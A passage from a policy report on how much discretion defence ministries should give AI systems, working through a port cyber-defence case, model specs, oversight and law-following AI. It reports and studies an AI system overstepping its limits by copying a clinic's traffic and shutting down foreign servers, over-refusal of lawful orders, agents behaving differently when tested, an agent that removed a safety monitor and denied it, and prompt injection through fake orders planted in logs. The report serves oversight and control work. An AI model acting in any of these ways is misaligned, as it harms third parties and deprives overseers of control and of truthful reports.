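| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the gap is 0.1, full discretion loses about an eighth as much as a fixed order, and the cap adds little. At 0.3, just past the crossover at about 0.29, full discretion is worse than a fixed order from an uninformed principal, but bounded discretion beats both. At 0.5, the cap has fallen to 1/2 and the agent always chooses it, so the principal gains nothing from the agent's knowledge. A ministry that considers only fixed orders and full discretion would therefore miss the best choice, bounded discretion, for every gap between 0 and 1/2.

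### When nobody knows the preference gap

A ministry will rarely know *b*, because a model may be too cautious in one kind of incident and too aggressive in another, and tests cover only some kinds. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those of language models. The choices were broadly similar but differed significantly on individual actions.

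If the gap *b* is uncertain, the expected loss from full discretion is the average of *b*², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. That is worse than a fixed order, even though full discretion looked safe in the table at a known gap of 0.1. Nine-tenths of the loss comes from uncertainty, so testing that reduces the uncertainty can justify wider discretion even if the model doesn't change.

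Limits still help when *b* is uncertain, but a cap restrains only a system that goes too far. Suppose *b* is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.2, which gives the same mean and standard deviation as before. Requiring every action to lie between 0.2 and 0.7 reduces the loss from 0.10 to 0.055. In practice, the lower limit would require the system to act in every incident, for example by preserving evidence and alerting an officer.

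### Why copies of one model do not correct each other

Suppose a command asks a hundred officers how strongly to respond and takes the average of their answers. If their gaps are independent, with the mean and spread just given, the variance shrinks to a hundredth and the loss falls to about 0.011. A hundred copies of one model share the same gap, so averaging their answers leaves the loss at 0.10. More generally, the variance of an average of *n* answers is

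*σ*² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

where *σ*² is the variance of one answer and *ρ* the correlation between any two. If the correlation is 0.5, no number of advisers can remove more than half of the variance.

Officers mostly handle separate incidents, so their judgments are not usually averaged. The expected loss per incident is then the same for officers and copies. But officers err in different directions, and colleagues can notice when one officer's decisions differ from the others'. Copies would make the same mistake at every port on the same night, and an attacker who learned how to trigger it could do so everywhere.

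Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies gives less protection than a government might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A ministry that wants a second model as a check should measure how often the two fail together on its own tasks.

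### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is irreversible harm. It caps losses and allows many good decisions to make up for a bad one, but good decisions cannot make up for a war started by mistake. Political controllers therefore have reason to forbid outright any class of actions that could cause such harm, even if discretion would do better on average.

The model also assumes that the principal knows *b* or at least its distribution. An agent that recognises a test could behave as though *b* were zero and so be given a higher cap. A good test record would then be weak evidence for giving it more discretion. Limits outside the AI model, such as network permissions it cannot change, do not depend on its preferences.

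A real agent also will not know θ exactly. If its estimate has an independent error with variance *s*², the loss from full discretion is *b*² + *s*², and an attacker who plants false data can make *s*² large. Even an AI system with perfectly aligned aims could therefore warrant little discretion on a network where it is easy to deceive.

Finally, the model puts every action on one scale and does not include an option for the system to ask. The three acts in the port case are different kinds of action, so each needs its own limit.

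### What ministers may lawfully hand over

Law has its own rules about delegation. Caputo draws several lessons from American administrative law, which governs agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts overseeing them:

- Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it and must speak explicitly on questions of major importance.
- Courts that cannot judge whether a technical decision was correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons.
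- Those reasons must be the ones the agency actually acted on, and not a justification composed afterward.
- Some matters may be unsuitable for delegation. Caputo suggests that people should design the rules for autonomous military AI, or closely supervise any AI that does.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and it is harder to apply to military work. American courts apply the intelligible-principle test leniently, so "keep the port's networks running" might well pass. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on reviewing agency decisions, also excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime. A defence ministry would have to adopt these disciplines voluntarily. Checking for true reasons is also harder with a language model, because its written explanation may not describe what produced its output.

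The starting point in British law is *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a company challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official had made the decision instead of the minister. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, so an official's decision counts as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for it, including for leaving an important matter to someone too junior.

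The doctrine has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order that detained him. Parliament can also expressly require a personal decision. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Secretary of State must personally decide to issue an interception warrant, and a judicial commissioner must normally approve it first.

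*Carltona* concerned a civil servant, and assuming that it extends to software would be risky. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Parliament would have had less need for that provision if *Carltona* already covered computers.

An Australian case shows what can go wrong without such a provision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to generate a letter telling a taxpayer that a lump sum would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded the interest. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that a decision requires a mental process as well as an outward act. The official had never considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing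 that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt as automation spreads.

The citizen lost in *Pintarich*, although the case may look like a protection against government by machine. A ministry could use the same reasoning to disown an assurance that its AI system had given. The reasoning would be less useful for defending an intrusion. If a statute lets a ministry copy private data only after an officer decides that this is necessary, and no officer considered the question, the ministry has not met the statute's condition. Some Australian laws deal with the problem directly. The Migration Act, for example, treats the output of an approved computer program as the minister's decision. This makes clear who is responsible for the decision but does not ensure that anyone considered it.

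### Nuclear release

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the clearest candidate for one that no state should delegate to an AI system, because the harm would be irreversible and false warnings are a known danger. American law comes close to reserving this decision to people but does not fully do so. The policy statement in the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* calls for "positive human actions" but sets no penalty or enforcement procedure. Its wording protects human control over the validation of orders and the steps that follow a president's decision more clearly than over the analysis that persuaded the president to act.

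The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would go further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. Internationally, a commission of experts recommended in September 2025 that AI should never be able to authorise a nuclear strike, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* from CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI is pessimistic that governments will listen.

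Banning AI systems from making the final decision does not solve the harder problem that a president with a few minutes to respond may rely entirely on a summary written by an AI system. To keep the decision human in practice, officials would also have to control which systems feed into the warning and planning process, and make sure that the president can see how those systems reached their assessments.

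### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the limits for conventional weapons. It requires designers to build weapons that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves after a person has switched them on.

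In a March note on the Anthropic dispute, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that this phrase allows a commander to assess the situation, decide to deploy a weapon and then let it operate by itself. The human judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The phrase does not require a person to approve each strike, although readers often assume it does.

Several of the directive's rules resemble the cap in the delegation model. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military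 need, but *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver.

The directive's scope is its main weakness for general-purpose AI. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover the port system or a language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve. The House committee's defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that the software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

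The White House set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for the update that NSPM-11 ordered, with yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a June letter, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and he warned that an enemy could manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident that made American forces lose access to foreign bases.

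No public text of the update had appeared by early December. Anyone relying on the 2023 version can check the Pentagon's directives website for a replacement. Congressional staff can also consult the notice that the Pentagon must send the defence committees within 30 days of a change, explaining its reasons.

The Senate committee's bill would write the review process into law and spell out more of what "human judgment" requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of its target selection. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon.

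Allied standards use similar phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, contrasts Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states, not including Australia, advocated in a joint statement in September 2025. A commander can't tell from either phrase which acts need approval or how long a person should spend on each, although "meaningful" sounds stricter than "appropriate".

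### Mission command

Armed forces already use a method called mission command to delegate to people who face unforeseen situations. A commander gives subordinates a purpose and a result to achieve, and lets them decide how to achieve it. The Prussian army developed the idea in the nineteenth century, when detailed orders could not keep up with events. Current US Army doctrine lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

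The instruction in the port case lacks most of what makes a mission order work, though it looks like one. A real order comes with caps in the form of boundaries, rules of engagement and lists of places that nobody may attack without permission. Officers have also trained together for years, so a captain ordered to hold a bridge does not need a warning against demolishing the hospital next to it. In the model, this shared training keeps *b* small and gives the commander a fair idea of its size.

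A language model may infer the point about the hospital too, since its training data includes a lot of writing about war and law. But the commander has less reason to count on the model to do so than on an officer. Commanders come to trust an officer by watching that person in varied situations, and a new version of a model may behave differently from the one they knew.

The backbrief, in which subordinates explain to their commander how they intend to carry out an order, does transfer to AI systems. A cyber command could give its AI system the proposed instruction, run it through several hundred simulated incidents and examine what it did in each. If the system shut down foreign servers in 30 of them, the commander would learn that the order was too loose before the system shut down an ally's servers in a real attack. The exercise is easy to repeat whenever the order or the model changes,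 though a system that recognises the simulation could still behave differently in a live attack.

### Whether human approval works

When an AI system might go too far, the usual response is to make a person approve its actions. This works only if the person catches its errors. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias, although some also distrust algorithms that deserve more trust.

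Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified aircraft, received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This is a reason to avoid short training courses that leave staff familiar with a tool but unable to judge it. The participants were members of the public, so the effect could differ in size among trained officers.

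Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a stronger effect. Their 558 participants judged whether people in drone images were enemies or civilians, heard a robot agree or disagree, and decided whether to fire. The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to 50%. They had committed to an answer before hearing the advice, so committing first is not enough to protect a decision. These participants were also untrained, and the images were deliberately hard to classify.

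In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining them tended to help where people alone were better than the AI. Requiring an officer's approval may therefore add a good deal when the question is whether an ally would object to an operation, but very little when it is whether a packet of data is malicious.

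Operations add time pressure. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each bombing target that a system called Lavender had marked, mainly checking that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said analysts examined each target independently. If the magazine's account is right, a human approved each target, but the approval was close to a formality.

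Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. It also concludes that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable while shifting blame to the person overseeing it. Green proposes that an agency show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

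A command could collect that evidence by mixing known bad recommendations into exercises and recording how many the approving officers reject. If they catch only three in ten, the commander should assume that approval will miss most errors and set the system's limits accordingly. The officers would also need to approve most of the sound recommendations, since rejecting everything would catch every planted error.

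### The port case

The cyber command should have allowed the system to block the intruder on the port's own network without asking, because speed mattered, an engineer could undo a mistaken block, and the port had agreed to be defended. But cutting off a crane's control system while the crane is lifting a container could kill somebody, so the command would still have to list the equipment that the system may isolate only with approval.

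The system should not have copied the clinic's traffic until a person with the legal power to authorise it had done so. In Britain this would probably have required an interception warrant, which a minister must personally decide to issue. Waiting would have done the port little harm, because the system could block the traffic coming from the clinic without reading patient records. It could also have preserved the port's own logs as evidence and alerted an officer, who could have telephoned the clinic.

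The foreign server is a harder case, because leaving it running might have let the attacker try another route. But the system could have taken the less drastic step of blocking connections from that server at the edge of the port's network. The most reliable limit would have been to give the system no credentials or tools for acting on computers abroad, so that it could shut down the server only if an officer supplied them. The drawback is that if blocking had failed, the port might have lost its network while the officer was deciding.

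An approval rule would also have required an officer who could judge the AI system's recommendation. At 02:10 the duty officer would have had four minutes to learn what the server did, with only the system's summary to go on, and might not have been able to read the language of the country where the server was. The command could prepare by keeping a list of allied contacts to call and by having the system report which other services run on a server before recommending a shutdown. A drill could leave the ambulance service out of the summary to test whether the officer asks what else runs on the server.

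If the same system defended twenty ports, one campaign by the attacker could lead it to make the same mistake at all of them within minutes. The command could limit the number of ports where the system may take a new kind of action before a person has reviewed the first instance.

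## Writing standing instructions for situations nobody foresaw

Even a system with tight limits must choose among the actions those limits allow. The port system could have blocked the intruder in several ways, and nobody had written down which to prefer. Standing instructions guide such choices, but they are only one influence on what the system does.

### How a system decides when no order applies

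Before a model receives standing instructions, its developer trains it to predict text and then rewards it for some kinds of answers over others. This produces tendencies that nobody can read off as a list of rules.

Most leading developers also write a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave, and use it to produce training examples and grade the results. The model does not execute the specification as a program. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification, whose main readers are people, as "an interface, not an implementation".

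The organisation that runs the system then adds its own instructions, usually as text that the model receives before each task. A ministry normally puts its standing instructions here. Staff can change them in minutes, much faster than retraining the model, but the model may misinterpret them.

Finally, the system infers what its controllers probably want. In an unforeseen situation it relies mostly on this inference, and it can infer too little or too much. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version of the spec on both errors. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. A port system that took its instructions literally might have ignored an intruder who was using a valid password,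 while one that inferred too much might have reasoned that any commander would want the attacker's server gone.

OpenAI argues that written rules will not become less important as models get better at inferring what to do. Intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make between competing values, and without a written rule people have nothing specific to debate or revise. This argument is even stronger for a government, because a minister can approve a written rule and a legislator can object to it, but neither can do much about an unwritten tendency in a model.

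### What the instructions must settle

A ministry has to decide whose order prevails, what it forbids outright, when the system must ask, and what it must report.

The first of these is difficult because commercial models come with a built-in ranking of instructions. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes five levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec. The highest is the "root" rules, which no message can override. Next are the "system" rules, which OpenAI sets, followed by the developer (the customer who builds an application), the user, and guidelines that give way to context. A ministry that bought the standard product would be a developer, and its officers would be users. The supplier's rules would then outrank the government's, raising the Anthropic dispute again in a different form.

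Rank within the government is a separate problem. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If a general and a lieutenant both send messages as ordinary users, the lieutenant's message at midnight could cancel the general's from noon. The ministry would need software that attaches the sender's authority to each message, and it would need to keep its standing instructions at a level that officers on shift cannot change. The same version gives no authority to text that the model finds in documents or tool outputs. A cyber command needs that rule because an intruder could leave a fake order in the port's logs.

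Outright prohibitions should name acts. "Obey the law" leaves the system to work out what the law requires, possibly in four minutes.

Rules on asking for guidance must also cover what the system does while it waits for an answer. In the 2025 version, a model defaults to inaction when two root rules conflict. That is sensible for an office assistant, but in the port case it would leave the intruder inside. The instructions should name a holding action, such as isolating the affected machine, and specify how long the system should maintain it if nobody answers.

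Reporting rules need to specify who receives reports as well as which events to report. If the system detects that an order may be illegal, reporting this to the officer who gave the order achieves little.

OpenAI also proposed a practical format in 2025 for a short record of a task's scope. The record lists the permitted tools, the maximum cost and a time after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Any AI system to which the model delegates work must stay within the same scope. A command could adopt most of this, but the time limit would need changing so that a port does not lose its defences if an officer forgets to confirm a new scope. At expiry, the system could fall back to holding actions instead of stopping.

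### What the published specifications contain

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which states how the model should act and why. OpenAI published its latest Model Spec that October. The two documents answer the ministry's questions in fairly similar ways.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose instruction prevails | Root rules, then OpenAI, the developer and the user | Usually Anthropic, then the operator and the user, but without a strict ranking |
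| Forbidden outright | Root rules, with separate "red lines" against uses such as mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction | Seven hard constraints, including help with mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and illegitimate seizures of power |
| When to ask | Before side effects that burden the user heavily or harm others beyond social norms | Above all before a destructive action; otherwise the model should keep working while it waits |
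| What to report | Signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, and disagreement with decisions, through proper channels | Unsafe behaviour by itself or other AI systems, to the people it works for; no unauthorised whistleblowing |
| Government versions | Covers ChatGPT and models sold to developers; the red lines extend to all deployments | Covers general-access models only |

Both documents require the model to accept correction. The October version added a root rule that GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. According to 日本時事新聞, the rule holds even when the model is confident that those people are wrong. The model must also treat its side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. If training instils this second rule, it would partly address the worry that a system behaves better in exercises than in a live attack.

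The same revision weakened another safeguard, the duty to control side effects. This used to be a root rule, but a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference. It could matter in a ministry, where the user may be an officer in a hurry. Still, an order to "keep the port's networks running" doesn't specifically permit stopping an ambulance service, so the port system should have asked first under either version.

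Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is the bluntest about putting human control first. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that it ranks control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. In the port example, the model would have to let the network be lost if the only way to save it was an unapproved attack on the foreign server. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

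A legislator cannot tell from any of these documents how a military system will behave. Anthropic's constitution says that some specialised models fall outside it, and a company spokesperson told Time in January that versions for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. The constitution also forbids damaging offensive cyber operations, while Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, so the public constitution cannot have been the only set of rules for the Pentagon. OpenAI's position is less clear, because its red lines rule out helping to create cyber weapons in any deployment, yet in May it agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Microsoft's draft is for Microsoft's own models, so a ministry that used another company's model through Microsoft's cloud could not rely on it. Officials should ask each supplier in writing which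 specification governs the version they are buying and how it differs from the public one.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes specifications written for government use. It recommends working through many borderline cases and seeking broad public support for a small set of constraints. Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. A ministry should pick incidents on which competent officers disagree, have its political controllers decide each one, and include their reasons in the specification. It could publish the prohibitions and the ranking of authority, and put operational details in a classified annex.

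### The case for law-following AI

A government specification would have to state whether the system should refuse illegal orders. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that it should. They propose designing AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws even when the person directing them demands it.

An official who receives an illegal order has a legal duty of their own and may go to prison for carrying it out. An AI agent that replaces the official and is trained only to obey has no such duty and cannot go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman". Courts can punish the person who gave the order, but only after the harm, and only if somebody discovers it. Secrecy, official immunity and pardons make punishment less likely when that person works for the government. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore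 argue that the law should impose duties on the agent itself, which they think is possible without granting it rights or legal personhood.

Refusal by subordinates has sometimes mattered a great deal. Forethought gives the example of South Korean commanders who declined orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis.

A law-following system declines to take part in a crime, but it does not investigate its controllers or call the police. OpenAI's root rules in 2025 similarly discouraged illegal acts but barred the model from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Commercial models are therefore already partly law-following. But the supplier chooses which laws count and how the model interprets them, and in a government system the legislature should make those choices.

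### Objections and replies

The first practical difficulty is choosing which laws the system must follow. A system that refused every technical breach of every regulation would soon be useless, so O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on important duties such as those in constitutional and criminal law. Foreign law is harder to handle, because shutting down a server in an allied country probably breaks that country's computer-crime law, but most espionage breaks foreign law too, and no intelligence agency will adopt foreign criminal codes in full. A workable list for a defence ministry might contain the constitution, domestic criminal and surveillance law, and the law of armed conflict. Operations against allies could have their own approval rule.

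Somebody also has to interpret the list. If the system defers to the agency's lawyers, it will follow their mistakes, including secret ones. In August 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004, after newspapers published it. An AI system that treated such opinions as binding would have raised no objection in the meantime. If the system relies on its own reading instead, an error in one model will be repeated in the legal decisions of every office that uses it.

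As a compromise, the system could start from published statutes and court rulings. If a secret opinion conflicts with them, the system could refuse to proceed until a named official signs for the decision and a copy of the opinion goes to a court or legislative committee with the right clearance. The official might still be wrong, but someone outside the executive would read the opinion.

When illegal orders are rare, most of a system's refusals can be mistaken even if it seldom refuses a lawful order. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is illegal, and that the system refuses 95% of illegal orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it will correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 999, so about nine refusals in ten will be mistakes. Officers would learn to ignore or evade them. Forethought, which favours more work on law-following AI, accepts that over-refusal is a danger and that rules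 which slow adoption have real drawbacks. Systems should reserve final refusal for clear violations and send doubtful cases to a lawyer on call. Before approving a system, a ministry should measure how often it obeys illegal orders and how often it refuses lawful ones, using orders like the ministry's own, including lawful orders that sound alarming.

The most serious objection is democratic. Feaver argues that civilians have the right to be wrong, and a machine that blocks an elected minister seems to take that right away. But a minister has no right to break a statute, and a refusal based on clear law carries out the decision of an elected legislature. This reply fails where the law is ambiguous. O'Keefe's proposal also lets the minister order a person to do the act instead, and that person can then refuse or answer for it. This second reply will weaken as ministries lose the staff who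 could do the work themselves.

A law-following system must still accept correction. It can decline to copy the clinic's data and also let an authorised engineer switch it off, because declining a task and resisting shutdown are separate acts. But a ministry determined to break the law could then replace the system with one that does not refuse, so law-following training needs outside control over who may change the model.

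### The soldier's duty to refuse

Armed forces have long experience with the same conflict. American soldiers may generally presume that an order is lawful, and they disobey at their own risk. But obedience is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had followed orders in the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, but the Court of Military Appeals upheld his murder conviction in 1973. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses a similar test for war crimes, and treats any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. In 1958 an Israeli military court convicted border police who had shot dead villagers returning home unaware of a curfew, and the judge described a manifestly unlawful order as one with a black flag flying above it.

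The test suits AI systems because it is narrow. The subordinate has to recognise only obviously unlawful orders, and ordinary legal disputes are left to lawyers. An AI system can do slightly more than a soldier under fire, since it can often refer a doubtful order to a lawyer and wait for an answer before acting.

A soldier can usually see the people he is ordered to attack, but an AI system has only its inputs. A dishonest commander can describe civilians to it as combatants, and an enemy can plant evidence that a lawful order is a crime. A commander can also divide an illegal operation among several copies of a model, with one compiling names, another finding addresses and a third planning routes, so that no copy handles anything manifestly unlawful. The standing instructions should therefore require that each copy be told the purpose of the whole operation, and a reviewer should examine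 the combined plan.

Some refusals rest on conscience instead of law. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court cleared Major Florian Pfaff, who had refused to work on military software because it might support the war in Iraq. The court relied on his constitutional freedom of conscience. Anthropic's constitution also allows Claude to decline work as a conscientious objector. But the court was protecting a right Pfaff held as a person, and a ministry has less reason to accept an AI system's moral objection to a lawful order. The ministry could still require the system to state its objection, which might be a useful warning.

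The soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders would not have helped in the port case, because nobody gave one. The system itself chose to copy the clinic's traffic, which probably broke the law on interception. A law-following system would have had to check whether its own plan was legal, as well as the instruction it received.

### A rule for asking or acting

Most of the system's choices will be lawful, and for these it needs a way to decide whether to consult someone. A simple rule compares the average cost of acting without permission with the cost of waiting. The system should act alone only if

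*p × H < D*

where *p* is the chance that its controllers would object, *H* the harm if they would, and *D* the cost of waiting for an answer. The values below are invented, on a common scale of harm.

| Act in the port case | *p* | *H* | *p × H* | *D* | Result | Break-even *p* (*D*/*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic on the port's own network | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 | 50 | Act | None |
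| Copy the clinic's data | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 10 | Ask | 0.1 |
| Shut down the foreign server | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | Ask | 0.2 |

The last column shows how much each decision depends on the estimate of *p*, the chance of an objection. The system can safely decide on blocking by itself because no value of *p* changes the answer. With the server, the system will act alone if it estimates *p* at 15% when the true figure is 50%.

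This is a serious weakness because the system estimates *p* itself. A system with a large preference gap is also likely to misjudge what its controllers would object to, so the rule is least reliable when the controllers most need it. An attacker can exploit the other side of the inequality. False evidence that the port will fail within a minute could raise *D* from 200 to 600, and the system would then shut down the server without asking.

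Controllers can reduce the first problem by setting *p* themselves. Officers could judge the system's proposed acts in exercises, and the command could record how often they object to each kind. If they object to 40 of 100 proposed shutdowns of foreign servers, the system should use *p* = 0.4 for those shutdowns and have no power to lower it.

The rule also depends on the approver stopping bad acts. If the duty officer catches only a share *q* of the acts the controllers would object to, asking prevents *q × p × H* of harm on average, and is worthwhile only if that exceeds *D*. An officer who catches three in ten prevents 150 points of harm in the server case, less than the 200 points lost by waiting. Under the formula, the system should then act alone, although acting alone is no safer than before. The sensible response is to forbid the act or find a better approver. Asking too often also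 lowers *q*. OpenAI warned in 2025 that repeated requests over trivial actions can teach people to approve everything.

The rule is unworkable for rare disasters. Consider an act that could start a war, with *H* at 1,000,000 and *D* still at 200. The system may act alone if *p* is below 0.0002, or one in 5,000. When no objection appears in *n* independent trials, a standard statistical approximation gives 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*, so the command would need about 15,000 exercises that closely resemble real crises, all without an objection, to justify letting the system act. No ministry will have that evidence, so the ministry should prohibit the act and accept that the prohibition will sometimes result in the loss of 200.

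The command in the port case could not have listed every clinic and foreign server in advance, but it could have written instructions about kinds of people and property:

- Do not read or copy the communications of anyone except the port operator, even to trace an attack.
- Do not change or disable any computer outside the port's network.
- Ask before any other act that could affect people outside the port, and state who they might be.
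- While waiting, isolate affected machines from the approved list and preserve the port's own logs.
- If the duty officer does not answer within two minutes, call the next person on the list and continue holding.
- Report every act taken without approval to the duty officer at once, and any suspected illegal order to the command's legal adviser.

The system may never take either of the first two actions. Only an officer with the legal power to take them could do so.

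### Whether trained principles carry over

Standing instructions work only if the system applies them to cases outside its training. OpenAI admits that its models do not fully follow its specification. One explanation it gives is that a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

Tests by outsiders have also found gaps. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' published rules and found that compliance differed by up to 20% between providers. Agents can fail in more worrying ways than chatbots. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, a week before the October 2026 Model Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and afterward denied it.

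The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), in which Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas in which they themselves were tempted, a role the training had not given them. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

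One possible reason stories help comes from a view Anthropic has surveyed, that training selects one of the many characters a model learned to imitate from text. Good examples of AI conduct would then give the model a better character to adopt. It is still an open question whether that character accounts for everything the model does.

Jack Lindsey's December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to particular tests, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. A ministry cannot predict from either account how a model will behave on a classified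 network under attack, where the orders, tools and stakes differ from those in the research.

A ministry adapting a model should include the reasons for its rules in the training material and leave out the incidents it will use for testing. If the model has trained on those incidents, a good score may show only that it has learned the test. The tests should also apply the same principle in new settings. A system trained to leave a clinic's data alone might be tested with data from a school, a law firm or a foreign embassy. If it asks before copying the clinic's files but copies the embassy's without asking, it has learned only a rule about clinics. Where a failure would be grave, training cannot replace limits on the system's credentials and tools.

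## Guarding against unlawful use by the people in command

Suppose the commander in the port case learns that an opposition leader is a patient at the clinic and orders the system to copy the medical records. A perfectly obedient system will do so. In the delegation model, the preference gap between the system and the commander is zero, so the commander loses nothing by giving it full discretion. But the commander is also an agent, who answers to a minister, who answers to a legislature and its voters. Such obedience makes it easier for the commander to escape their control. Forethought therefore treats misuse by leaders as a danger that remains even when AI is aligned, in the sense of doing what its controllers intend.

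### Why illegal orders have needed many people

A leader who wants to arrest opponents or close a parliament has always needed other people to find the opponents, guard the doors and write the paperwork. Any of them can refuse, delay or leak. Suppose each person who must know about an order has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. If the order needs 100 people, the chance that somebody exposes it is 87%. If three people and an AI system can do the same work, the chance falls to 6%. Real people's decisions are not independent, since fear and courage both spread, but the number of people involved still matters.

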